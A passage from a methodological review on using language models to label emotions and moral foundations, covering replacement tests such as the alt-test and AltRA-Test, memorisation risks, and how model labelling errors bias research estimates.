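Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied disagreement in the Twitter and Reddit moral corpora. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and Google's Flan-T5 on these corpora in several ways and correlated each model's entropy with the annotators' entropy. All the models were fine-tuned, so the results don't show what a prompted model would do.

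| Model and training | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa, share of annotators for each label | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Flan-T5, majority labels, 30 sampled answers | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Flan-T5, each annotator's answer separately, 30 sampled answers | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Flan-T5, states how many of 30 annotators would agree | 0.48 | 0.20 |

RoBERTa matched the spread of human answers best when it was trained directly on the share of annotators who chose each label. Its macro F1 on majority labels was then only slightly lower than after training on majority labels (0.82 versus 0.83 on Twitter, and 0.71 versus 0.73 on Reddit). On Reddit, however, models trained on shares gave predictions that were too uncertain for comments on which annotators had agreed.

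Flan-T5 failed almost completely to reproduce the spread of human answers when it was trained on every annotator's answer and then sampled. When the sampled model was trained on majority labels instead, sampling worked worse than having a model state the proportions for the Twitter data, but better for the Reddit data. The advantage that Ni and colleagues found for stated proportions may therefore not extend to all models and labels.

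Falk and Lapesa also tested how much of the human disagreement they could predict from the text alone. Features such as length, emotional tone, irony and named people or places explained about 18% of the variation on Twitter and 10% on Reddit. Texts that were longer, more complex or ironic caused more disagreement, while personal stories caused less. Some of the remaining variation must come from the annotators' own views and from chance, which a model that sees only the text can't predict.

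### Predicting individual annotators

If disagreement depends on who is reading, a model might match the spread of human answers better by predicting each annotator's answer and then combining the predictions. In a 2025 competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), fifteen teams predicted either the spread of answers or the answers of particular annotators. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. None had emotion or moral labels, but judgments of irony and sarcasm depend on the reader in a similar way.

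The three leading teams all predicted each annotator's answers and derived the spread from those predictions. The winners fine-tuned a language model and included as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible in its prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) came second overall with ten examples for each annotator in the prompt. The third team used a much smaller model based on BERT and beat both at predicting individual annotators' answers on the two smallest datasets, where the same four people had labelled the texts and explained their answers.

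The winning team's language models improved a great deal when given an annotator's past labels, but hardly at all when given age, gender and similar information. This agrees with the 2024 finding that models usually matched single annotators better than combined labels, since a person's habits are easier to pick up from examples than from a description.

The gains were modest where many people had labelled the texts. On irony, with 506 annotators, the winners predicted individual answers with an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a model can predict how a new group of people would divide.

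## Statistical tests for replacing a human annotator

A researcher with 50,000 unlabelled comments has to choose between hiring people and running a model. F1, divergence and correlation measure how closely the model's labels match people's, but they don't provide a threshold for "close enough". An F1 of 0.6 might be poor on one dataset and better than most people manage on another. Replacement tests check whether substituting the model for one annotator would make the labels worse by more than the researcher is willing to accept.

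### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with one person at a time. Their test, the alt-test for short, needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. It works as follows:

1. Hold out one annotator.
2. For each text that person labelled, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the person, and the share who agree with the model.
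3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the person's result to allow for the model's lower cost, and use a t-test to check whether the model's result is reliably higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

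Suppose the model is closer to the remaining annotators on 40 of 200 texts, the held-out person is closer on 50, and they tie on 110. The model does at least as well as the person on 75% of texts, and the person does at least as well as the model on 80%. With a margin of 0.15, the model needs to exceed 65%, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The model "beats" an annotator if it is not worse by more than the margin, so if the results for two other annotators were the same, it would beat all three, even though each of them was closer to the group more often. With 100 texts and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.07 and the model would fail the test.

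Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. In their experiments, almost every model failed when the margin was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Adding four examples to the prompt helped nearly all the models, while chain-of-thought prompting lowered results in 45% of cases. In one dataset, experts had rated replies to questions from queer teenagers on ten qualities. Every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other qualities, and none passed on the remaining four. They note that the models often struggled with qualities that required more emotional intelligence or an understanding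 of context.

To rank models, Calderon and colleagues use the average advantage probability, which is how often the model does at least as well as the held-out annotator, averaged over all annotators. They prove that a model would score 100% if it always gave the panel's majority label, so a model can get a perfect score without reproducing any of the disagreement among annotators.

### Rare labels

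When a label is rare, most comparisons are ties, and a program that never applies the label can win most of the rest. Suppose a program never marks sanctity, and three people label 1,000 Reddit comments with the error rates that Skorski and Landowska estimated for the average annotator. If sanctity is present in 10% of comments and people err independently, the program ties with a held-out person on about 946 comments. It is closer than that person to the other two people on 45, mostly because it avoids the person's false alarms, and further away on 9, so it would beat every annotator even without a margin.

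A model with Claude Sonnet 4's estimated error rates would be closer to the other annotators' labels than the held-out person on about 39 comments and further from them on 93. It could still pass the test with a margin of 0.15, but its advantage probability would be 91%, compared with 99% for the program that never finds anything.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test by always giving the most common answer. To correct for this, they weight each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so the few texts that most annotators labelled as sanctity count for much more. This adjustment is essential for moral foundations and rare emotions.

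### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model can join a group of annotators without noticeably changing how much the group agrees. They replace each person in turn with the model, calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each altered group, and compare the average with the original group's alpha. The model passes only if the average is reliably within a set margin of the original alpha, above or below. To set the margin, they multiply the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people by a fraction that the researcher chooses.

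| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini in one place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random answers in one place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for GPT-4o mini | Pass | Fail |

He and colleagues conclude that a model can replace people more easily in matters of taste than in fact-checking. GPT-4o mini's failure on political statements is weak evidence for this, and a pass would have been just as uninformative, because one person among 43 has little influence on the group's alpha. The model changed alpha by only 0.002, and even random answers lowered it by only 0.008, well within the margin.

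The calculation also uses the number of resamples as its sample size, so generating more resamples can lower the p-value without adding any data. The two-sided rule is also a drawback for someone who only wants good labels, because it rejects a model that raises agreement by more than the margin.

### AltRA-Test

Both tests need many labels from each annotator, but large datasets often divide the work among people who each label only a few texts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs of items each, too few for a meaningful alt-test of any one person, so the paper reports only the advantage probability.

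Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, avoid the problem by ignoring who gave each answer. Their test needs at least three human answers per text:

1. Draw a random sample of texts from the dataset, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the dataset itself.
2. For each text, draw three of the human answers at random.
3. Make a copy of this panel and replace one of the three answers with the model's.
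4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all texts, once for the human panels and once for the mixed panels.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if agreement falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin for panels of three is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.38, the margin is 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.062, so the mixed panels' agreement has to stay above 0.318. Disagreement can therefore rise by up to a tenth, from 0.62 to 0.682. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

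Letting the panel's disagreement rise by 10% allows the model a larger margin, because the model is in only two of the three pairs of answers in a mixed panel. If the model uses each label as often as people do, it can disagree with people 15% more than they disagree with one another before the panel's disagreement rises by 10%. With human agreement of 0.38, the model's agreement with people could be as low as 0.287.

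Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 through simulations in which each text had a true label. With 200 texts and four possible labels, models that made fewer errors than people passed 98% of the time, and models that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With 100 texts, the better models passed 88% of the time. Yes-or-no labels are harder to test. Only 82% of the better models passed with 200 texts, so a researcher who tests each moral foundation separately would need more.

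Because alpha corrects for chance, the program that never marks sanctity also fails this test. With the same error rates as before, three people have an alpha of about 0.21, and the margin is 0.08. Replacing one person with the program lowers alpha to about 0.09, which is a larger drop than the margin allows. The model with Claude's error rates would raise alpha to about 0.24 and pass.

The alt-test and AltRA-Test don't always agree on real data. Omar and colleagues compared them on nine datasets and got the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. The two tests passed similar numbers of models overall, 42 for the alt-test and 44 for AltRA-Test, but on an irony dataset the alt-test passed none of the 11 models and AltRA-Test passed nine. Researchers should therefore choose the test and the margin before seeing the results.

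### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every format, which left 201 model-dataset pairs.

| Prompting | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 37.3% |
| Five examples | 35.3% |
| Chain of thought | 35.3% (71 pairs) |
| Majority vote over these three | 41.3% |
| Whichever prompt worked best for each pair | 47.3% (95 pairs) |

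With automatic prompt optimisation, tested only on openly available models, 18.8% of pairs passed, against 19.8% for chain of thought with the same models. As in the earlier experiments on emotion and moral labels, chain of thought brought no overall benefit. The dataset mattered more than the prompt or the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech.

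The 47.3% figure is somewhat inflated because each model had four or five chances on the same texts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which applied the alt-test to grading students' answers, shows how much extra chances can help. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. A researcher who picks the best of dozens of combinations should test it again on new texts.

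Three of the 20 datasets are close to emotion or moral labelling. FER+ contains photographs of faces with eight possible expressions. *Scruples* contains real-life anecdotes, with five possible verdicts on the conduct they describe. The texts in the loneliness dataset have ratings for how intense the loneliness is, on a five-point scale. These are the mixed panels' agreement scores with each model's best prompt:

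| | Facial expressions | Moral verdicts | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Lowest agreement within the margin | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Best openly available model | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

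All three Gemini models passed on facial expressions and moral verdicts, and none of the openly available models passed on either. The two GPT models' average drops are within the margin on both, but a pass also requires the drop to stay within the margin in 95% of repetitions, so the averages alone don't show whether these models passed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement on the moral verdicts from 0.38 to 0.45. If it used each of the five verdicts about as often as people did, its agreement with people was about 0.48, well above their agreement with one another. We would expect this from a model that usually gives the most popular verdict. As with the earlier tests of moral decisions, the result may not carry over to moral-foundation labels.

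No model came close to passing on loneliness. People agreed on it more than on anything else in the study, so disagreement among them can't explain the failure. The same three annotators rated every text, and they may have shared conventions that the instructions didn't convey. Giving the models five examples improved all 11 of them, which supports this explanation, and GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.32 to 0.59.

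### Low agreement and shared mistakes

When human annotators hardly agree, even a model that answers at random can pass the test, because there is little agreement for it to disrupt and the margin is wide. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random models never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but they passed 6% to 12% of the time when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. The researchers therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their datasets, mostly of preferences between images, videos or voices, have agreement of 0.12 or less, so passing on them shows little about a model's ability.

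None of these tests can detect a mistake that people and the model share, because the model's wrong answer then raises agreement. A bias that only the people share can also count against a model. When Omar and colleagues gave the simulated people such a bias, AltRA-Test passed better models only 91% of the time, because their correct answers counted as disagreement.

Omar and colleagues could check the test against correct answers on one dataset of small photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, which people label correctly 94% of the time. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when a true label exists and people usually find it, but emotion and moral labels can seldom be checked this way.

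### Testing each group separately

A model can match a panel overall but match some of its members poorly. In another simulation, annotators belonged to a larger and a smaller group with different true labels. A model that followed the larger group often passed, even when it was somewhat less consistent than the human annotators. When the smaller group was heavily outnumbered, a model that followed it rarely passed, even if it was more consistent than the human annotators.

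Omar and colleagues suggest that studies aiming to represent each group run the test separately within each one, with panels drawn only from its members. They tried this on a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Four models passed with panels drawn from all the annotators. The researchers then divided these annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Only Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

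This is a reason to look more closely at those models, but weak evidence that they misread Latinx annotators in particular. All the failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on a model makes at least one narrow failure more likely. The Latinx annotators also agreed with one another more than any other group (0.25, compared with 0.20 overall), which makes the margin slightly stricter. Agreement among White annotators was only 0.14, below the minimum the researchers recommend for using the test.

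Calderon and colleagues suggest other adjustments for subjective tasks, such as giving more weight to certain annotators or to texts that a single person flagged. This can protect a minority reading, but the researcher has to decide in advance whose reading deserves more weight.

### Testing for human-like disagreement

A model passes the standard version of AltRA-Test if it raises agreement. A model that always gives the majority reading would pass, so replacing people with it makes the labels more consistent but hides some of the disagreement among annotators.

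Omar and colleagues' equivalence variant fails a model that changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction. It needs far more data. Even with a slightly wider margin (a factor of 0.125), a simulated model exactly as reliable as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 texts, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A model that fails isn't necessarily worse than people, since it may be more reliable or the sample may be too small.

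The variant still can't show whether a model reproduces the spread of human answers. Given enough texts, a model could pass by giving the majority label most of the time and a random label otherwise, with just enough randomness to match the human level of agreement. Its disagreements would then be unrelated to which texts divide people. Omar and colleagues leave for future work a test that compares the full spread of answers on each text.

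### Applying the tests to emotion and moral-foundation datasets

The 20 datasets don't include GoEmotions or any of the moral-foundation corpora, and a brief search found no study that applies any of these tests to them. Bulla and colleagues come closest by comparing GPT-4 with held-out Reddit annotators, but they use no margin or significance test. Skorski and Landowska rank models among annotators by percentile, which doesn't test replacement either.

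AltRA-Test would suit GoEmotions, where at least three people labelled each comment but different people labelled different comments. Each emotion would need its own yes-or-no test, since annotators could choose several. Agreement is probably too low to test some emotions, such as annoyance, nervousness and grief. Their kappa is below 0.2, the recommended minimum for alpha, although the two measures are not identical.

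The Reddit and Twitter corpora have enough annotations for either test. Skorski and Landowska count 61,226 on Reddit and 128,454 on Twitter, which is thousands per annotator. However, sanctity labels are rare. Under the majority rule, a random sample of 300 comments from the original Reddit release would contain only about six labelled sanctity. A useful test for sanctity would need a much larger sample, or one that oversamples sanctity comments and corrects for the oversampling in the analysis.

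The news annotations are unsuitable in their current form. There are 73,001 annotations for 54,867 passages, an average of 1.3 per passage, so most passages don't have three annotators, let alone three who were looking for the same foundation. Researchers would need to collect new annotations from at least three people per passage, all looking for the same foundation and recording when they don't find it.

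## What a good or bad score does and does not show

A score measures how well two sets of labels match. By itself, a low score does not show that the model is bad at the task, and a high score does not show that it outperforms people, judges as people do, or can supply data for research. Researchers usually want to draw these conclusions and treat the score as evidence for them.

### "The model is worse at the task"

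A model can score low because its instructions differed from the human annotators'. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, the models had much less guidance than the people who labelled the Twitter and Reddit moral corpora.

| | People who labelled the two corpora | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the labels | Explained in a coding guide and in training | Names of the five foundations and their opposites |
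| Unclear cases (Twitter) | Stay close to what the text expresses, and don't speculate about the author | No guidance |
| Practice | Repeated sessions for Twitter, two months for Reddit | None |
| Feedback | Discussion of early disagreements for Twitter, selection of the best five of 27 trainees for Reddit | None |
| Choices | Ten virtues and vices or "nonmoral" for Twitter, eight categories for Reddit | True or false for each of five foundations |

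Annotators and a model can disagree simply because they had different labels to choose from. Reddit annotators could label a general moral judgement "thin morality", but the model had to pick a foundation or report no moral content. This may explain why Skorski and Landowska give a comment condemning a therapist as an example of moral content that people missed. The annotators may have noticed the condemnation and labelled it thin morality, which a comparison limited to the five foundations would not record.

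Emotion prompts can give just as little guidance. The prompt that Inoshita and colleagues used for GoEmotions lists 28 labels without defining them. Its only examples are two sample answers, "admiration" with "joy" and "neutral" alone, and neither is paired with a comment. They show the model the answer format, but not how to tell annoyance from anger.

Longer instructions don't always help, as the *MoVa* test of added definitions showed. It is more informative to test whether a fine-tuned classifier can learn what the prompted models miss. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared prompted models with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on three political datasets. On the one about threats, the five best prompted models all missed the same 40% of the texts that human coders had labelled "yes". RoBERTa got more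 than half of these right. The texts evidently contained enough information to predict the coders' labels, but the prompts didn't convey the coders' threshold for a "yes". Some of RoBERTa's success may come from learning how common each label is.

The result for the label "unclear" was the opposite. RoBERTa correctly labeled only one of 44 texts that all five prompted models missed. It may have had too few examples to learn from, since the dataset has just 120 "unclear" texts, or the coders may have used the label inconsistently. A low score on such a label is weak evidence about any model's ability.

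Agreement among several models doesn't prove that the coders were wrong, either. In the threat data, when at least one of two prompted models got a text wrong, both did 63% of the time, on average. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 12%.

Content filters can lower a score too. In additional experiments by Skorski and Landowska, Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models rejected about 10% of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual. Such filtering affected less than 1% of texts for the models in their published results. A study that counted each rejected tweet as having no label would report extra misses unrelated to the model's ability to recognize moral language.

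The fairest comparison gives people and models the same instructions. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik did this for their 500 moral judgements, each a choice between two answers. They told both groups to judge each scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances and add no hypothetical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three people on 88% to 89% of items, while two people agreed with each other on 88%.

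These models were probably still slightly behind a person, even though the scores look tied, because a majority is a more reliable reference than one person. If people make independent mistakes at a constant rate, two people who agree 88.1% of the time are each right about 94% of the time, and a fourth person would match the majority of three others about 93% of the time.

The published kappas give the opposite impression, at about 0.85 between the models and the majority and 0.755 among the people. Since percentage agreement is nearly equal, the kappas can differ this much only if they were calculated with different levels of chance agreement, which work out to about 22% for the models and about 51% for the people. One calculation probably pooled the answer options from all five question types and the other didn't.

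### "The model is better than people"

A high score could mean that the model was trained on the human labels. GoEmotions, EmoBank and the three moral datasets came out between 2017 and 2022, before the models in the recent comparisons were trained. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for the public datasets in their experiments.

*WinoWhat* (2025), a study of common-sense reading tests, explains that a model's exposure to a test comes in degrees. The model may have read about the task, seen the test items, or seen the items with their labels. Reading papers about GoEmotions gives a model a mild advantage because they describe the categories, but a model that has stored the label file could repeat the answers. One collection of training text contains 58.2% of the items in an older common-sense test, the Winograd Schema Challenge.

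*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models can also reproduce the items of widely used psychological questionnaires, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. This is only indirect evidence about whether models have memorised labelled corpora, because they memorise text more readily when it occurs often in their training data. A questionnaire has a few dozen items that appear on many websites, whereas the label for a single Reddit comment may exist only in copies of one data file.

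Chochlakis and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their 2024 results on GoEmotions and the Reddit moral corpus, because the prompted models did worse than traditional methods. They make the argument in one sentence and don't test it. It is a reasonable argument against full memorisation, since a model that had stored all the labels and used them would score well, but a low score doesn't rule out partial memorisation. If a model has memorised 10% of the labels and gets half of the others right, its accuracy is 55%, which is still poor but 5 points higher than if it had got half of all the labels right without memorisation.

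The argument also can't rule out memorisation in a model that scores well, because memorisation would produce a high score. The low scores of 2024 models don't show how much of the data later models have memorised. Larger models tend to memorise more, and the data has had more time to end up in the training sets of newer ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first for sanctity on the Reddit corpus under the Dawid–Skene model, but it missed 69.5% of the sanctity labels under the any-annotator rule. A model that had stored every annotator's answers and was using them would probably not have missed so many, so wholesale memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the high rank. This evidence is indirect, and direct tests of memorisation on GoEmotions and the moral corpora seem to be missing. Researchers could run one by having people label texts written after a model's training ended.

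But some new human labels may come from a model. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), researchers asked online participants to write the morals of stories, 588 in all, and then removed answers that looked model-written. They acknowledge that this filter favours human answers that differ from a typical model's. Leaving model-written answers in makes models look more human than they are, but the filter may have the opposite effect.

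If a model matches a person's own label on 60% of texts, but annotators copy 30% of their labels from that model, measured agreement rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, even though the model hasn't improved.

Having people approve or correct a model's labels is a poor way to create a reference for scoring that model, because seeing the labels can influence people's own judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers who saw a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted their labels towards those suggestions. Experts, or people who know the community that wrote the texts, might resist more, but the study didn't test this. GoEmotions and the moral corpora predate ChatGPT, so their labels are probably free of this influence, though they are also the labels that models are most likely to have seen in training.

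Whether a model outperforms people also depends on which people it is compared with. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a model look good by deliberately choosing weak annotators. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera raise a related problem with an earlier study of stability, which compared several models with one pool of crowd workers. A single pool will vary less than several models, so a fair comparison would use several pools.

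One model's small lead over another may not be real. An audit that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite found that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, enough to change which models scored best.

### "The model judges as people do"

A model can give the same answer as a person for a different reason. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik collected both judgements and the reasons for them, chosen from fixed lists. For everyday acts judged wrong, the list had ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. Other items gave a request and an excuse for not fulfilling it, and asked whether the excuse was reasonable. People and models also classified the excuse as irrelevant, morally right, morally wrong, or showing that the duty was impossible to fulfil.

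In one of these items, a driver is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies that the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

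For everyday acts, people and the leading models both named harm most often, but it made up 41.3% of the principles people chose and 34.7% of those the models chose. The models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% compared with 18.4%) and promise-keeping and truthfulness less often.

People don't always choose the same reasons as one another, so these differences need a human baseline.

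| Agreement on reasons | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, excuses (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Type of excuse (same answer) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| What someone deserves (same answer) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

On the principles for excuses, people overlap with models almost as much as with one another (0.24 versus 0.27). Machidon and Centa Strahovnik describe this as the strongest divergence because it is where people and models overlap least. The type of excuse is better evidence of a real difference, since people agree with one another on it 63% of the time and with models only 54% of the time. The last column includes four weaker open models, so the leading models may be closer to people than that column suggests.

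The study had only five annotators, all with broadly Central European backgrounds, and the researchers chose the items deliberately rather than at random. Also, when a model selects a reason from a list, that reason may not be what led it to its answer.

A researcher who used these models to measure how often people appeal to respect or to promises would get distorted results, even if the models' judgements of right and wrong were nearly correct. Using several leading models wouldn't restore the human range of reasons, because the reasons they choose are more alike than the reasons people choose.

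### "The labels can be used in research"

Researchers who label thousands of texts usually want a total or a comparison, such as the share of comments that appeal to sanctity. A rater who is better at labelling individual texts can give a worse estimate of that share.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments truly express sanctity, and Claude Sonnet 4 and the average person each label all 1,000 with the error rates Skorski and Landowska estimated for Reddit.

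| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Misses / false alarms | 7.9% / 9.5% | 55.4% / 3.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91% | 70% |
| Sanctity comments found | 92 | 45 |
| Other comments marked by mistake | 86 | 33 |
| Reported share | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Claude finds twice as many of the sanctity comments as the person does, but its estimate of their share is almost 8 percentage points too high, while the person's is only about 2 points too low. The person's estimate is closer because their 55 misses and 33 false alarms largely cancel out. Claude has too few misses to offset its false alarms among the 900 other comments.

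Whether Claude or the person gives the better estimate depends on how common sanctity is. If 30% of comments expressed it, Claude's labels would give an estimate of 34.3% and the person's would give 16%. With these error rates, Claude's estimate is closer only when more than about 17% of comments express sanctity, and the share on Reddit is probably well below that.

If the error rates are known, the bias is easy to remove:

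true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The corrected estimate is (0.178 − 0.095) / (0.921 − 0.095) for Claude and (0.078 − 0.037) / (0.446 − 0.037) for the person, and both equal 10%. Claude's better balanced accuracy becomes an advantage after the correction, because the divisor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1 and a smaller divisor magnifies chance variation more. With 1,000 comments, the corrected estimate has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 1.5 percentage points for Claude and 2.1 for the person.

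However, the error rates have to come from similar texts. Claude's estimated miss rate for sanctity is 7.8% on Twitter, almost the same as on Reddit, but its false positive rate is higher on Twitter, at 12.2%. Using the Twitter rates to correct the 17.8% reported for these Reddit comments would give 7% instead of 10%.

### Comparisons between groups

Many studies compare groups, for example on whether one community appeals to sanctity more than another. If a labeler's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured difference will be smaller than the true one. With true shares of 10% and 20%, Claude would report 17.8% and 26%, a difference of 8.2 points, while the average person would report 7.8% and 11.9%, a difference of 4.1 points. Claude's labels would therefore be more useful for this comparison, even without a correction.

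Error rates that differ between the groups are more dangerous. Suppose both communities have a true share of 10%, but members of one often use religious words casually, which raises Claude's false positive rate for that community from 9.5% to 15%. Claude would then report 17.8% for one community and 22.7% for the other, a difference of about 5 percentage points even though the true shares are equal. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates the milder cases with an example using numerical scores, in which systematic error left the relationship between two variables almost unchanged and random error made it harder to detect.

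In a simulated drug study in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026), an annotator who made random errors gave a better estimate of the drug's effect on side effects than two more accurate annotators whose errors depended on whether patients were treated. The true regression coefficient was 1.0. The first annotator mislabelled 15% of records at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62. The second was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among the others, which gave 0.37. The third was 93.8% accurate but missed far more side effects among untreated patients, which gave 1.43.

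Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. One study had tested a literacy programme by scoring children's essays. The estimated effect of the programme was 0.44 with human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with model scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

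The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to credit officials with good economic news than to blame them for bad news. Two of the eight models produced labels that reversed this finding. Because the direction of the result depends on the choice of model, one model's labels aren't enough to establish it. The original estimates aren't necessarily correct either, because the human labels also contain errors.

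In a much larger test, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 37 labelling tasks, including GoEmotions, to make 2,361 comparisons between groups of texts, such as tweets that mention Trump and tweets that don't. They ran each comparison with human labels and with labels from 18 models, using several prompts for each task. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the human-label result on whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, or on its direction.

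Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Labels from the smallest models did so in about 50%, barely better than the 53% that random labels would have produced. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

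The measure makes some disagreements look larger than they are. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels counts as a contradiction, although the two results are almost the same. Error rates approached 70% near the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But wrong conclusions were also common far from the threshold, so borderline cases don't explain them all.

Being free to choose the model and prompt also makes it easy for researchers to get the result they want. In 94.4% of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they try.

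Differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain, but this doesn't show that wording is harmless. Their analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and it controlled for F1, so it left out any effect that prompts had by raising or lowering F1.

Baumann and colleagues also report that passing the alt-test doesn't guarantee sound conclusions, and that agreement among human annotators doesn't predict which tasks are likely to produce wrong ones. Their evidence for the second finding is weak because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Most of the tasks with several annotators then had an alpha of 1 (perfect agreement), which left little variation to study.

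### Correcting estimates with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers can have people label a random sample of the texts under study instead of relying on error rates from another study. Two related methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, use such a sample to correct an estimate based on model labels.

For a simple share, the basic version of prediction-powered inference works as follows:

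1. The model labels all 50,000 comments and marks 17.8% of them as sanctity.
2. Experts label a random sample of 1,000. They mark 100, while the model marked 178 of the same comments.
3. The model therefore overestimates the share by 7.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 17.8% gives 10%.

If the experts' labels are correct, the corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. But the experts' sample alone would have given the same 10%, with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. With Claude's error rates, the corrected estimate has the same standard error, so having Claude label the other 49,000 comments doesn't make the estimate more precise. Claude makes so many false alarms that the difference between its labels and the experts' varies from comment to comment almost as much as the experts' labels do.

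Design-based supervised learning makes better use of the model, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains. It first trains a predictor on the hand-labelled sample. In this example, the predictor learns that about 52% of the comments Claude marks express sanctity, and about 1% of those it doesn't mark. It then gives every comment a corrected value. For a comment without a hand label, this is simply the prediction. For a hand-labelled comment, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give the formula

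corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / sampling probability

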